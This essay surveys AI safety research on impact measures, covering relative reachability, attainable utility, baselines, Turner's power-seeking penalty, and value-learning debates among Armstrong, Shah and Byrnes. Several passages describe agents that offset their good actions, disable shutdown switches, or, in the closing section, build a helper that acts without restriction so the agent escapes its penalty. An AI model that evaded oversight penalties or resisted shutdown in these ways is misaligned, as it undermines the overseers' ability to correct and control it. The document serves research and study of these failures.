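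A reader imagined that someone will later pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the balance of salts is wrong. The robot must therefore not tip the water out and refill the bucket from the pool. The reader tried to build a measure that would get this right without asking what people want. It relies on the fact that some descriptions are much more useful than others for predicting what a physical system will do. For a shaken box of sand, the total mass and average speed of the sand are useful, but a string of digits computed from the position of one atom is not. The robot would have an hour to act, and an action would count as reversible if the robot could use a second hour to bring all the useful quantities back to roughly what they would have been otherwise. A small difference in the salt of a swimming pool soon stops affecting any of these quantities, but a wrecked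 reactor affects many of them. The reader also suggested a simpler rule, that the robot should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. This would allow it to shuffle cards but not to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow in just the right way.

Armstrong answered that people's idea of "similar enough" doesn't follow physics. If any liquid will do, the robot can replace the water with purple-tinted alcohol, but if people want that particular bathwater, no replacement is acceptable. The reader's sketch would probably protect the reactor and lose the bathwater, which might be an acceptable trade-off. The trade-off looks worse for harms that involve little energy, such as a small amount of poison in a reservoir.

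Another participant pointed out that designers can build preferences into an AI before anyone writes a penalty. If the AI's model of the world has no variable for salt, nobody can tell the AI to care about salt. Armstrong agreed that leaving out the variable is a partial choice of preferences. In the earlier post, he had warned that such choices are often hidden in a model's assumptions and cause trouble when those assumptions fail. For example, a designer who simulates a room with a vase but no air has already chosen to treat the vase as important and the air as unimportant.

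### The planetary orbits

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2021, using Yudkowsky's task of placing two identical strawberries on a plate. Armstrong thinks a powerful AI can't do even this limited task safely unless it has human values from the start. He contrasts this with the view that researchers can first learn to make such an AI do anything at all safely, such as copying a strawberry, and add human values afterwards.

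He asks what such an AI should do if it discovers that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. An AI that measured impact by displaced mass could therefore reduce its total impact by killing everyone, if that helped it restore the orbits.

The example refutes displaced mass as a measure of impact, but a designer could choose another quantity. Armstrong uses several examples to argue that every physical quantity people have tried ranks some disaster below something nobody minds. He lists other very large effects that people don't care about, such as chaotic changes in the weather and different children being born because different couples happen to meet. But people care intensely about some physically small effects, such as whether a key invention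 gets made.

A commenter argued that people are not indifferent to the weather, but leave it to luck because they can't control it. Anyone able to steer a hurricane away from a city would care a great deal about doing so. An AI that can foresee such effects therefore faces a harder problem than a person does, because it can no longer treat them as accidents. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent if the same weather arrived six days early. Both remarks support the idea that an AI needs more information about preferences as it gets better at prediction.

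In Armstrong's other example from 2021, no choice is obviously neutral. Suppose the AI copies the strawberry using a universal constructor, a machine that can build almost anything. When it has finished, it must decide who, if anyone, may use the constructor. Dismantling the machine would bring the world closest to its original state, but would also withhold a technology that could cure diseases or make weapons. The AI therefore has to weigh the possible cures against the possible weapons or let somebody else decide.

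### The chemical plant

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives a more practical version of the argument. David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans imagine an AI that controls a chemical plant and can choose between reactions that make the same product but different waste. The AI's reward is proportional to the rate of production, and its designers subtract a penalty for how much more waste, by mass, the plant releases than it would if it weren't running.

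Suppose that two reactions each make 10 tonnes of product, but the first releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and the second releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. If the AI's score is the tonnes of product minus μ for each tonne released, the first reaction scores 10 − μ and the second scores 10 − 5μ. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive value of μ, so no penalty makes the AI choose the oxygen reaction. When μ rises above 10, both scores are negative and the AI shuts down the plant.

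Designers can fix this by giving toxic waste a larger weight than oxygen, but only if they know which substances people want to avoid. Lindner and colleagues add that the AI would need the same kind of information to pursue a good side effect, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. They note that some newer measures let designers assign values to different kinds of effect, but they consider how to specify those values still an open problem.

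The plant is a good test because its designers sensibly chose a physical quantity that usually goes along with harm, and the AI found a case in which it doesn't. But the example doesn't rule out every value-free measure. Poisoning a river also reduces what people and machines can do with it afterwards, so a measure of lost options might penalise the toxic reaction without a list of toxic substances.

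### How much the AI needs to know

Suppose Armstrong is right that some information about human preferences is necessary. A short list of things to leave alone would be manageable, but if low impact requires a complete theory of human values, defining it is no easier than defining those values.

In 2019 Armstrong thought the problem was strictly easier than defining a friendly utility function, one that a powerful AI could safely maximise. He observed that people disagree enormously about morality but much less about how a low-impact AI should behave. People of every political, moral and cultural persuasion would accept the advice not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents. Since the same advice suits many different sets of values, it must contain less information than any one of them. In the discussion of the bucket, a participant remarked that impact measures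 may use human preferences as long as they need less input than learning human values in general, and Armstrong fully agreed.

This is a sound argument that low impact needs less information, but the smaller amount may still be hard to specify. Armstrong also illustrates the agreement with a single easy example, the vase, which most people would protect, and cites no survey of which side effects people mind. People might disagree about an AI that put a local shop out of business, or one that photographed a whole street while delivering a parcel.

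By 2021 Armstrong thought the gap between partial preferences and full values was small for a powerful AI. He accepted that an unconstrained superintelligence could make a cup of tea without destroying the world. But to judge which trade-offs were acceptable, he argued, it would need to understand so much about human preferences that "it may as well be fully aligned anyway". One reader suggested that an AI might find it easier to recognise morally neutral effects than improvements. Armstrong answered that a neutral action often has good and bad effects that cancel out, and the AI has to understand both to balance them.

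Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He imagines a personal assistant whose employer, Alice, could make one of two requests. She could ask the assistant to help her as much as possible, be very sure to avoid anything she would regard as catastrophic, and do nothing if in doubt. Or she could ask the assistant to turn all her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thinks the first request is basically doable, because the assistant can watch Alice, ask her questions and act only when several independent signs suggest that she would approve. The second is much harder, and a single mistake in the utility function could be disastrous.

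Byrnes thought Armstrong might be picturing a long list of things Alice cares about, each of which takes the designer some effort to add. The list needed for cautious help would then be nearly as long as the full list, so the designer might as well finish it. Byrnes replied that an AI could form a decent concept of uncontroversial, norm-following behaviour by watching a lot of YouTube videos. The designer would then have to motivate the AI to stay within that concept. More complicated norms would require more videos, but motivating the AI would take the same effort.

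"The same effort" may still be a large effort, and nobody in the exchange claimed to know how to do the second job reliably. But if Byrnes is right, Armstrong's argument about quantity is much weaker, because the length of the norms doesn't matter if the designer doesn't have to write them down.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, took a similar position. He agreed that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values and that any realistic safe AI will contain information about them. But he called this a very weak conclusion, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of that information, possibly more than he did. He proposed that an AI should do whatever a well-motivated human would do on someone else's behalf. Armstrong raised the case of an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either design will take the world into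 unknown territory. Shah answered that a good personal assistant would explain the two possibilities and ask.

If the AI can predict its user's answer under every phrasing of a question, and finds that the answer depends on the order of the options, Shah said it should ask the user how they would like to be consulted. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can choose at random or take an average. He expected most difficult cases to be unlikely, unimportant or solvable by asking. He had in mind failures in which the AI doesn't know what its user wants. For example, an AI might think it acceptable to inject someone with heroin because the person will then want more.

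Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that asking would be enough. He imagined a user whose friend sends a new moral argument, which the AI can't safely pass on because a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend. Shah thought the AI should explain its worry and let the user decide. Dai replied that incautious people would then fall for the manipulation, and cautious ones would stop discussing philosophy with anyone. Shah thought such cases were real problems, but mostly not failures to know human values.

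Armstrong's follow-up challenges an assumption behind the assistant comparison, that existing norms cover what an AI can do. An AI might make a video to persuade someone of a reasonable plan, with a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that viewer. An observer would see an ordinary video that convinced somebody. Existing norms permit persuasive videos, but they developed among people who couldn't hypnotise each other with colours. Byrnes's method might therefore fail even if it pointed the AI at exactly the right norms.

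Armstrong also thinks an AI needs to understand people before it can know when to consult them. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. An AI that cared only about getting human feedback might fill the universe with artificial people who constantly gave it feedback. Shah's assistant is safe because it is well-motivated, and Armstrong suspects that giving an AI that motivation already requires much of human values.

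The follow-up ends closer to Shah's view than the first post did. Armstrong says everyone in the discussion agrees that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, provided it knows enough "structural assumptions" to work out the rest when it needs to. Shah believed a system for consulting people could provide those assumptions, but Armstrong thought it might not.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

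In the comments on the follow-up, a reader argued that a person of good will could help even an alien. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, if she was careful until she had learned how the alien thought. Armstrong had a mathematical reason to doubt this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that nobody can work out what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

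Consider someone who drinks tea instead of coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit this behaviour perfectly.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What the person drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Picks what they want most | Tea |
| Coffee | Picks what they want least | Tea |
| Nothing in particular | Takes tea regardless of what they want | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann call a complete description of a person's behaviour a policy, written π. A reward function R describes what the person wants. A planner p describes how the person turns wants into actions, including their biases and mistakes, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, so more observation couldn't help.

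Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. An AI that serves a person without making assumptions about the planner could therefore do very badly. To show how badly, they apply an earlier result about regret, which is how far an AI falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

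Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any correct pair of planner and reward function can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to the policy:

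- The person wants nothing and simply follows π.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, so anyone who misses a train wanted to miss it.
- The person is perfectly *anti*-rational and wants the opposite of everything they do.

The result about reversed preferences is more troubling. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose we have the true account of what a person wants and how they fall short of getting it. If we reverse both parts, the new account fits the person's behaviour equally well and is almost exactly as simple.

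The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which a few basic operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that no accepted definition of a reasonable language exists. They also offer only informal arguments, not a proof, for their conjecture that the true account is more complicated than the absurd ones. One of these arguments is that a realistic account has to include an enormous amount of detail about human biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a well-known puzzle of choice after hearing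 an argument.

The theorem applies to partial preferences as well as complete ones. If an observer can't distinguish R from −R, they can't tell whether someone wants vases intact or wants them broken but always acts against that wish. Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the listener must assume that the speaker more or less means it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

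The theorem doesn't show that an AI needs many of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from enough data. This is compatible with Byrnes's and Shah's position, because the information that behaviour can't supply might be only a small part of what a careful assistant needs.

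### What people have already arranged

One such assumption can come from Amodei and colleagues' observation that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that uses the present state of the world as evidence of what people care about. For example, if a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it. A robot could infer that they want it intact without being told.

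Under the reversed account, people in the room want the vase broken but are very bad at breaking it. Shah and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the state of the world reflects people's efforts to get what they want. Their method therefore adds an assumption about how people plan, as Armstrong and Mindermann say any such method must.

Lindner and colleagues divide a complete reward function into one part for the task and another for how the AI should treat its surroundings. If people have already arranged their surroundings well, leaving things as they are roughly approximates the second part. An ordinary impact penalty therefore relies on a fact about human preferences, even if they don't appear in its formula. It will work better in places like kitchens and offices than in places that nobody has arranged.

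A reader applied the same reasoning to Armstrong's bucket. People seldom leave something precious unattended in a cheap-looking container that is in somebody's way. The robot could therefore assume that the water is ordinary, and if it destroyed the husband's bathwater, the owner would have been careless to leave it there. Most people would probably accept this from a human visitor. The state of the world is less informative about people's preferences when they have never been able to affect the thing in question. Nobody has arranged the planets, for example, and an AI cannot examine how people have handled a new kind of toxic waste in the past.

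The AI can ask about whatever it can't infer. Lindner and colleagues mention work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change, and chooses the questions it will learn the most from. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the AI could treat a large impact penalty as a sign that it should ask the designer for feedback, instead of simply subtracting the penalty. That would mean fewer pointless questions about moving six centimetres, although a mass-based measure would still not have prompted a question about the toxic waste.

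### When the concepts come apart

Armstrong's later work concerns what happens when an AI meets a situation that its information about preferences doesn't cover. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains "model splintering" as the breakdown of the features that a goal or reward is built on. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept into the new situation, as physicists did with mass and energy when relativity replaced Newton's theory. A car painted a new colour is a trivial case.

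Armstrong illustrates the problem with pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures doesn't need to distinguish the smile from the word. Once it learns to change the writing, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark in which an AI must notice when two features no longer occur together and produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

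A second example uses pictures of handwritten digits, with one digit above another. The training pictures contain either two zeros or two ones. Hundreds of features could explain the labels, including the upper left curve of a single zero, but people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. Armstrong found that new, unlabelled pictures can narrow the choice. If many of them combine a zero with a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but a different distinction matters if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

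This partly supports people who want a value-free measure, because an AI can learn from facts about the world, without any information about preferences, which features may occur separately. But those facts don't show which feature people wanted. An AI could learn that smiles and captions are separate things and still need someone to tell it that people wanted the smile.

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong was less worried about strange extrapolations such as "grue", which had defeated his earlier scheme with two AIs. Filan suggested that a person might want a high bank balance until some date and a low one afterwards. Armstrong said the AI should ignore this possibility unless the person's words or behaviour suggested it. Where several reasonable extrapolations remain, the AI could combine them conservatively, for example by adding up their logarithms so that it avoids scoring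 very badly on any of them. He admitted that this doesn't really work when two extrapolations are exact opposites. The reversed preferences in his theorem with Mindermann are opposed in this way.

Armstrong described corrigibility, too, as an extrapolation. People know what a well-intentioned human assistant is like, and the task is to extend that concept to a superhuman AI. Shah had made a similar comparison the year before, but Armstrong treated the extension as the main difficulty.

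Armstrong believed that the total amount of information about human preferences is at least finite, because it can't exceed the judgements of every living person about every realistic situation they could encounter with their minds intact. How much of it an AI needs depends on how well the AI extrapolates. If it extrapolated extremely well, which Armstrong didn't expect, it could work out the rest from a vague indication of some good outcomes. Otherwise, people would have to supply more examples. He knew of no theory that guaranteed success or failure, and he thought experiments would settle the matter sooner than theorems.

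## The view that impact can be measured by what remains possible

Breaking a vase rules out every plan that needed the vase intact, such as filling it with flowers or selling it. A kitchen fire rules out far more plans. Because serious damage tends to remove many possibilities at once, a designer might measure damage by counting the possibilities lost, without first finding out which ones anyone wanted.

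Two of the best-known value-free measures of impact are based on what remains possible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalising an agent for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes penalising it for changing how well it could pursue a range of goals other than its own task.

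### Counting the states within reach

In both papers, an agent moves through a small simulated world one step at a time and collects reward as it goes. A state is a complete description of that world at one moment. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

reach(x; y) = max E(γᴺ)

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the strategies the agent could follow. The discount factor γ (gamma) is greater than 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state.

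The simplest penalty is 1 − reach(c; b), which measures how hard it would be to get from the current state c back to the baseline b. But it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent makes the baseline unreachable, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. This is a problem for tasks that require irreversible steps. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of making an omelette in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The agent has to break an egg, and after that it gets no additional penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

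Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

R = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b; x) − reach(c; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. Each state contributes the reachability it has lost compared with the baseline, and a state that has become easier to reach contributes nothing. Breaking a hundred vases now brings a larger penalty than breaking one, because it makes more states unreachable. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus βR, where β (beta) weights the penalty, as μ does in the general form.

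### A room with one vase

In an invented example, a room has a vase that is either intact or broken and a robot that is on either the left or the right, which gives four states. The robot can roll from side to side and knock the vase over from either side, but it can't mend the vase. In the baseline, the vase is intact and the robot is on the left. Let γ be 1, so that distance doesn't matter.

From the baseline, the robot can reach all four states. If it rolls to the right, it can still reach all four, so R is 0. If it breaks the vase, the reachability of the two states with an intact vase drops from 1 to 0. The total loss is 2, so R, the average loss over the four states, is 0.5.

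With γ at 0.9 and one step per action, the penalty for rolling would be 0.0475, because some states would be a step further away. The penalty for breaking the vase would be ten times as large, 0.475. A discount therefore adds a small penalty for changes the robot can undo.

Another version of the example adds a layer of dust on the floor that is either smooth or scuffed. Rolling scuffs it permanently, but knocking over the vase doesn't. The three features give eight possible states, and γ is 1 again. The robot can reach six of them from the start, since it can't get to the right while the dust is smooth. If it rolls to the right, it loses access to the two reachable states with smooth dust, so R is 2/8. If it breaks the vase without rolling, it loses access to the three reachable states with an intact vase, so R is 3/8.

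| Features in the description | Number of states | R for rolling right | R for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot and vase | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Robot, vase and dust | 8 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The same physical events happen in every row. If the designer leaves out the vase, the robot can break it without penalty. If the designer includes the dust, the penalty for crossing the room is two-thirds of the penalty for breaking the vase. A sensible designer would leave out the dust because nobody minds if it gets scuffed, but that is a value judgement, even though no preferences appear in the formula. Armstrong had warned about preferences hidden in a model's assumptions in this way.

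The judgement is modest, since a designer who lists vases, doors and people doesn't have to decide how much any of them is worth, and the same list would work for many tasks. But the judgement becomes harder to avoid as the description becomes more detailed. If the states recorded the position of every air molecule, almost any movement would rule out nearly all the states an idle robot could have reached. All actions would then get about the same penalty, which is the saturation Yudkowsky described.

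Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value access to some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, which the agent could learn from human feedback. The measure would then explicitly depend on partial preferences.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

The same penalty can produce very different behaviour depending on the baseline b. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall off and break.

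The first candidate is the starting state, in which the vase is intact. An agent with an unrelated errand would have its penalty rise if the vase broke, even if it had never touched the vase, so it has a reason to lift the vase off the belt. This looks helpful, but the agent would also try to prevent any other change. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the belt is in a sushi restaurant, and the agent takes away a dish that a customer is about to eat, which they call interference.

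The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase on the belt breaks in that world too, so an agent with a different task leaves it alone. If the agent's task is to rescue the vase, it lifts the vase off the belt and collects its reward. Afterward, the world contains an intact vase that the baseline doesn't, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. This failure is called offsetting, and an AI that cures cancer and then restores the old death rate fails in the same way.

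The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once, when it lifts the vase and collects the reward. After that, the vase stays safely off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what people have arranged. The starting state suits a world that people have already arranged to their liking. Inaction suits one where they have started useful processes, such as the belt that delivers the sushi. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep adjusting those processes in response to the agent's actions.

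Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing can no longer prevent the breakage, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model of the world to simulate doing nothing for many steps, once from the state after its action and once from the state it would have been in without the action. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

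In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues found a case that rollouts don't fix. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the default is that the door stays open and the vase breaks, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does better because it compares the outcome with a world where the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact.

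Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since it cancels an effect of the agent's work on its task. People want the agent to close the door but not to undo its rescue of the vase. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the ordinary inaction baseline and leave this distinction to the task reward. Instead of rewarding the agent once for lifting the vase, the designer would reward it in every state where the vase is intact. That is reasonable, since a designer has to specify the task anyway, but it requires the designer to know which consequences of the task people want to last.

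Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares its whole plan with doing nothing for that period. The agent would have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to undo something it did years ago, which other people may have come to rely on.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. At almost any moment on a winding road, a car would crash if its driver did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving agent would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee inside the car, because the crash in the do-nothing baseline would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better default for driving, but a designer would need a different one for surgery or cooking.

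### Side effects as lost future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that gave good results in examples. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues justify it by proposing that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase matters because somebody may ask the agent to put flowers in it. On this account, a designer has to define only the range of possible future tasks, not the side effects themselves.

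In the basic version, each future task i is to reach some goal state, and the agent gets an additional reward for being able to do such tasks well:

reward(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that people will ask for task i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s, measured by how reachable the task's goal is. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over. Before that, it is 1 − γ, the chance that the task ends at any given step.

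This version leads to interference. A person eating a meal makes future tasks involving the meal impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that starts each future task from the inaction baseline. The real agent gets the reward for a future task only when both agents reach the goal. If the meal would have been gone anyway, the second agent can't complete a task that needs it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

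For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the second agent needs two steps to reach some goal. If the real agent also needs two steps or fewer, the task is worth 0.81 to it, with no bonus for arriving early. If its earlier actions have left it five steps away, the task is worth 0.59. The difference of 0.22 equals the penalty that relative reachability would give that state. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same incentives in any world without chance events, and that the agent never has a reason to interfere there.

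Choosing what to compare against is harder when events are random. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a visitor will walk in and knock over the vase. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and keep the vase safe in the other 90%. To do this, it needs to compare the results of its actions with what would have happened without it on this particular occasion, not with an average over both possibilities. In a simulation, the designer can rerun the same random events without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

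Preferences could enter through the probabilities F(i). If all states are equally likely goals, a request to arrange the dust in a particular pattern counts as much as a request for flowers. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn more realistic probabilities from people. The agent would then still have to learn about people, but what they might want done next is a narrower question than what they value.

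### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each of which is a reward function that it never actually pursues. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for goal i, the total discounted reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The formula compares a with doing nothing at this one step, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline.

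The agent then maximises

task reward − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ (lambda) is the weight and Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three of these goals, and that after doing nothing the agent could get 10, 6 and 4 points on them. The scale is 20. If an action changes these numbers to 9, 6 and 6, the penalty is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and the agent loses 0.15λ. It pays for the goal that became easier as well as for the one that became harder.

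Dividing by the scale makes λ easier to interpret. An action that left the agent unable to score anything on any auxiliary goal would incur a penalty of exactly λ. In most of the small worlds that Turner and colleagues use, completing the task ends the agent's session and so has this effect. Completing a task worth 1 then gives a net reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never completes it if λ is above 1. This gives a designer a starting point for choosing λ, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe value exists. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to scores other than attainable utility and adjusts λ while the system runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

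Relative reachability is nearly a special case of this measure. A designer could approximate it by using one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and counting only losses. Turner and colleagues instead choose auxiliary goals at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1, and report that as few as five were enough in their small worlds.

Random goals can carry useful information about impact because attainable utility scores the best outcome still available, not the outcome that happens. Averaging random utility functions over the outcome that happens couldn't distinguish a nuclear war from a yellow light. The best of k random numbers between 0 and 1 is k/(k + 1) on average, so an agent that can reach 99 outcomes has an expected best score of 0.99 on a random goal. Ruling out one outcome lowers that score by about 0.0001, while leaving only three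 lowers it by 0.24, to 0.75. (This calculation is not from the paper.) The war therefore counts as a much larger loss than the yellow light, as long as the war leaves the agent with many fewer outcomes. The number of outcomes still depends on the description, as it did with the dust.

Although nobody minds if an agent becomes better at useful things, Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable utility as well as losses, to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. If it disables the switch or hides in the factory, its attainable utility will be much higher than if it had done nothing. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise this gain, but the absolute value in their formula means that it is penalised heavily.

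The agent needs rollouts to detect the effect of disabling the switch early enough. If it has two steps in which to disable the switch, it can do nothing at the first and still disable it at the second, so a one-step comparison shows little difference between acting and waiting. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 in one such case, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the discount factor in their experiments. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

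### Power instead of side effects

Turner came to think that this last feature mattered more than protecting vases. He developed the argument in posts from 2019 and 2020, listed on his website under *impact regularization*. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it with more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off. Turner conjectures that when an agent's goal differs from what people want, the best plans for that goal tend to be catastrophic *because* they involve gaining power. If so, a designer can prevent catastrophes by penalizing the agent for gaining power, without having to list what people value. Turner later included the original paper in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

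His ideal agent gets its task reward minus a penalty for changing its own power. If told to make paperclips, it wouldn't build a chain of factories or copy itself, because those plans would greatly increase what it could do, but it could still make production a little more efficient. The agent's ability to achieve random auxiliary goals can stand in for its power, because power helps with nearly all of them.

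Turner thinks this approach avoids many of the older difficulties. The agent doesn't have to work out which physical changes count, because it examines only its own abilities. Rearranging unreachable stars would be an enormous physical change, but it wouldn't affect what the agent could do. The agent also doesn't have to trace distant effects, such as storms, back to its own movements. Earlier measures relied on a harmful plan causing a change they were designed to detect, whereas Turner wants to remove the agent's reason for making such a plan.

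Turner gave the same kind of answer to Armstrong's bucket of water example. Armstrong asked how a robot could tell which changes matter to people, and Turner replied that it shouldn't try. He argued that if the robot looks far enough ahead, kicking the bucket into the pool will change its attainable utility for most goals, so it will walk around the bucket. He saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone.

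Another participant thought this missed Armstrong's objection, which was about telling valuable buckets from worthless ones. Turner accepted this as a clear summary, but thought the deeper disagreement was about what an impact measure needs to do. Armstrong repeated that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences determine when.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes the kick, but the robot will still do it if the task is worth enough. The penalty is the same for tap water and for a dead husband's bathwater, so a λ low enough to let the robot kick the first also lets it kick the second. A reader of the exchange pointed out that the measure does track some kinds of value. Losing a mixture of salts that is useful for many purposes and expensive to make would set many goals back by roughly the cost of replacing it, while losing a cheap mixture would set few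 goals back much. The measure would therefore protect the expensive mixture but not the bathwater, which is useful for hardly anything.

Turner considers losing the bathwater a tolerable mistake because people could still switch the robot off and correct it. This is a good reply if catastrophes come from agents seeking power, but it is weaker for damage that an agent does incidentally. An agent that releases a tonne of toxic waste from the chemical plant isn't trying to gain anything by it, and its attainable utilities may barely change if the river plays little part in its auxiliary goals.

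Turner gave the conjecture about power a 70% chance of being true. If it was, he thought his ideal agent had an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe, so the chance of both was about 60%. He gave 65% to the more practical claim that, for agents less capable than people, some version of the method would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks. He also admitted that a penalty on power restrains good agents along with bad ones. For example, people couldn't ask such an AI to secure the world's future single-handedly, because that would take a great deal of power.

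All these estimates are about the ideal concept. Turner said that any formula for the concept still differed from it, and Armstrong found a way to exploit that difference.

### A helper that doesn't count

The formulas for relative reachability and attainable utility concern what *the agent* could do. In a 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong asks what happens if the agent builds another agent. In his example, a robot on a grid has the parts for a helper beside it. The robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to have a robot press a red button, so its penalty depends on how quickly it could get that button pressed.

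Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is zero whenever the robot does nothing. Once the helper is running, the robot can therefore stand still for ever without penalty, whatever the helper does. It only has to avoid a penalty while building the helper, which it does by programming the helper to wait for two turns and then act without restriction. During those two turns the robot could still go straight to the red button, exactly as before, so its attainable utility never changes.

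Rollouts make this harder. Armstrong's robot can get around some rollouts by telling the helper to preserve the robot's attainable utility as long as the robot follows the simulated strategy, and to act freely otherwise. This fails if the simulated strategy is to do nothing, because the robot also does nothing in reality, so the helper never gets the signal to act freely. Armstrong corrected the post after a reader found this flaw. He argues that when the simulated strategy is to do nothing, the measure behaves like one with the ordinary inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists.

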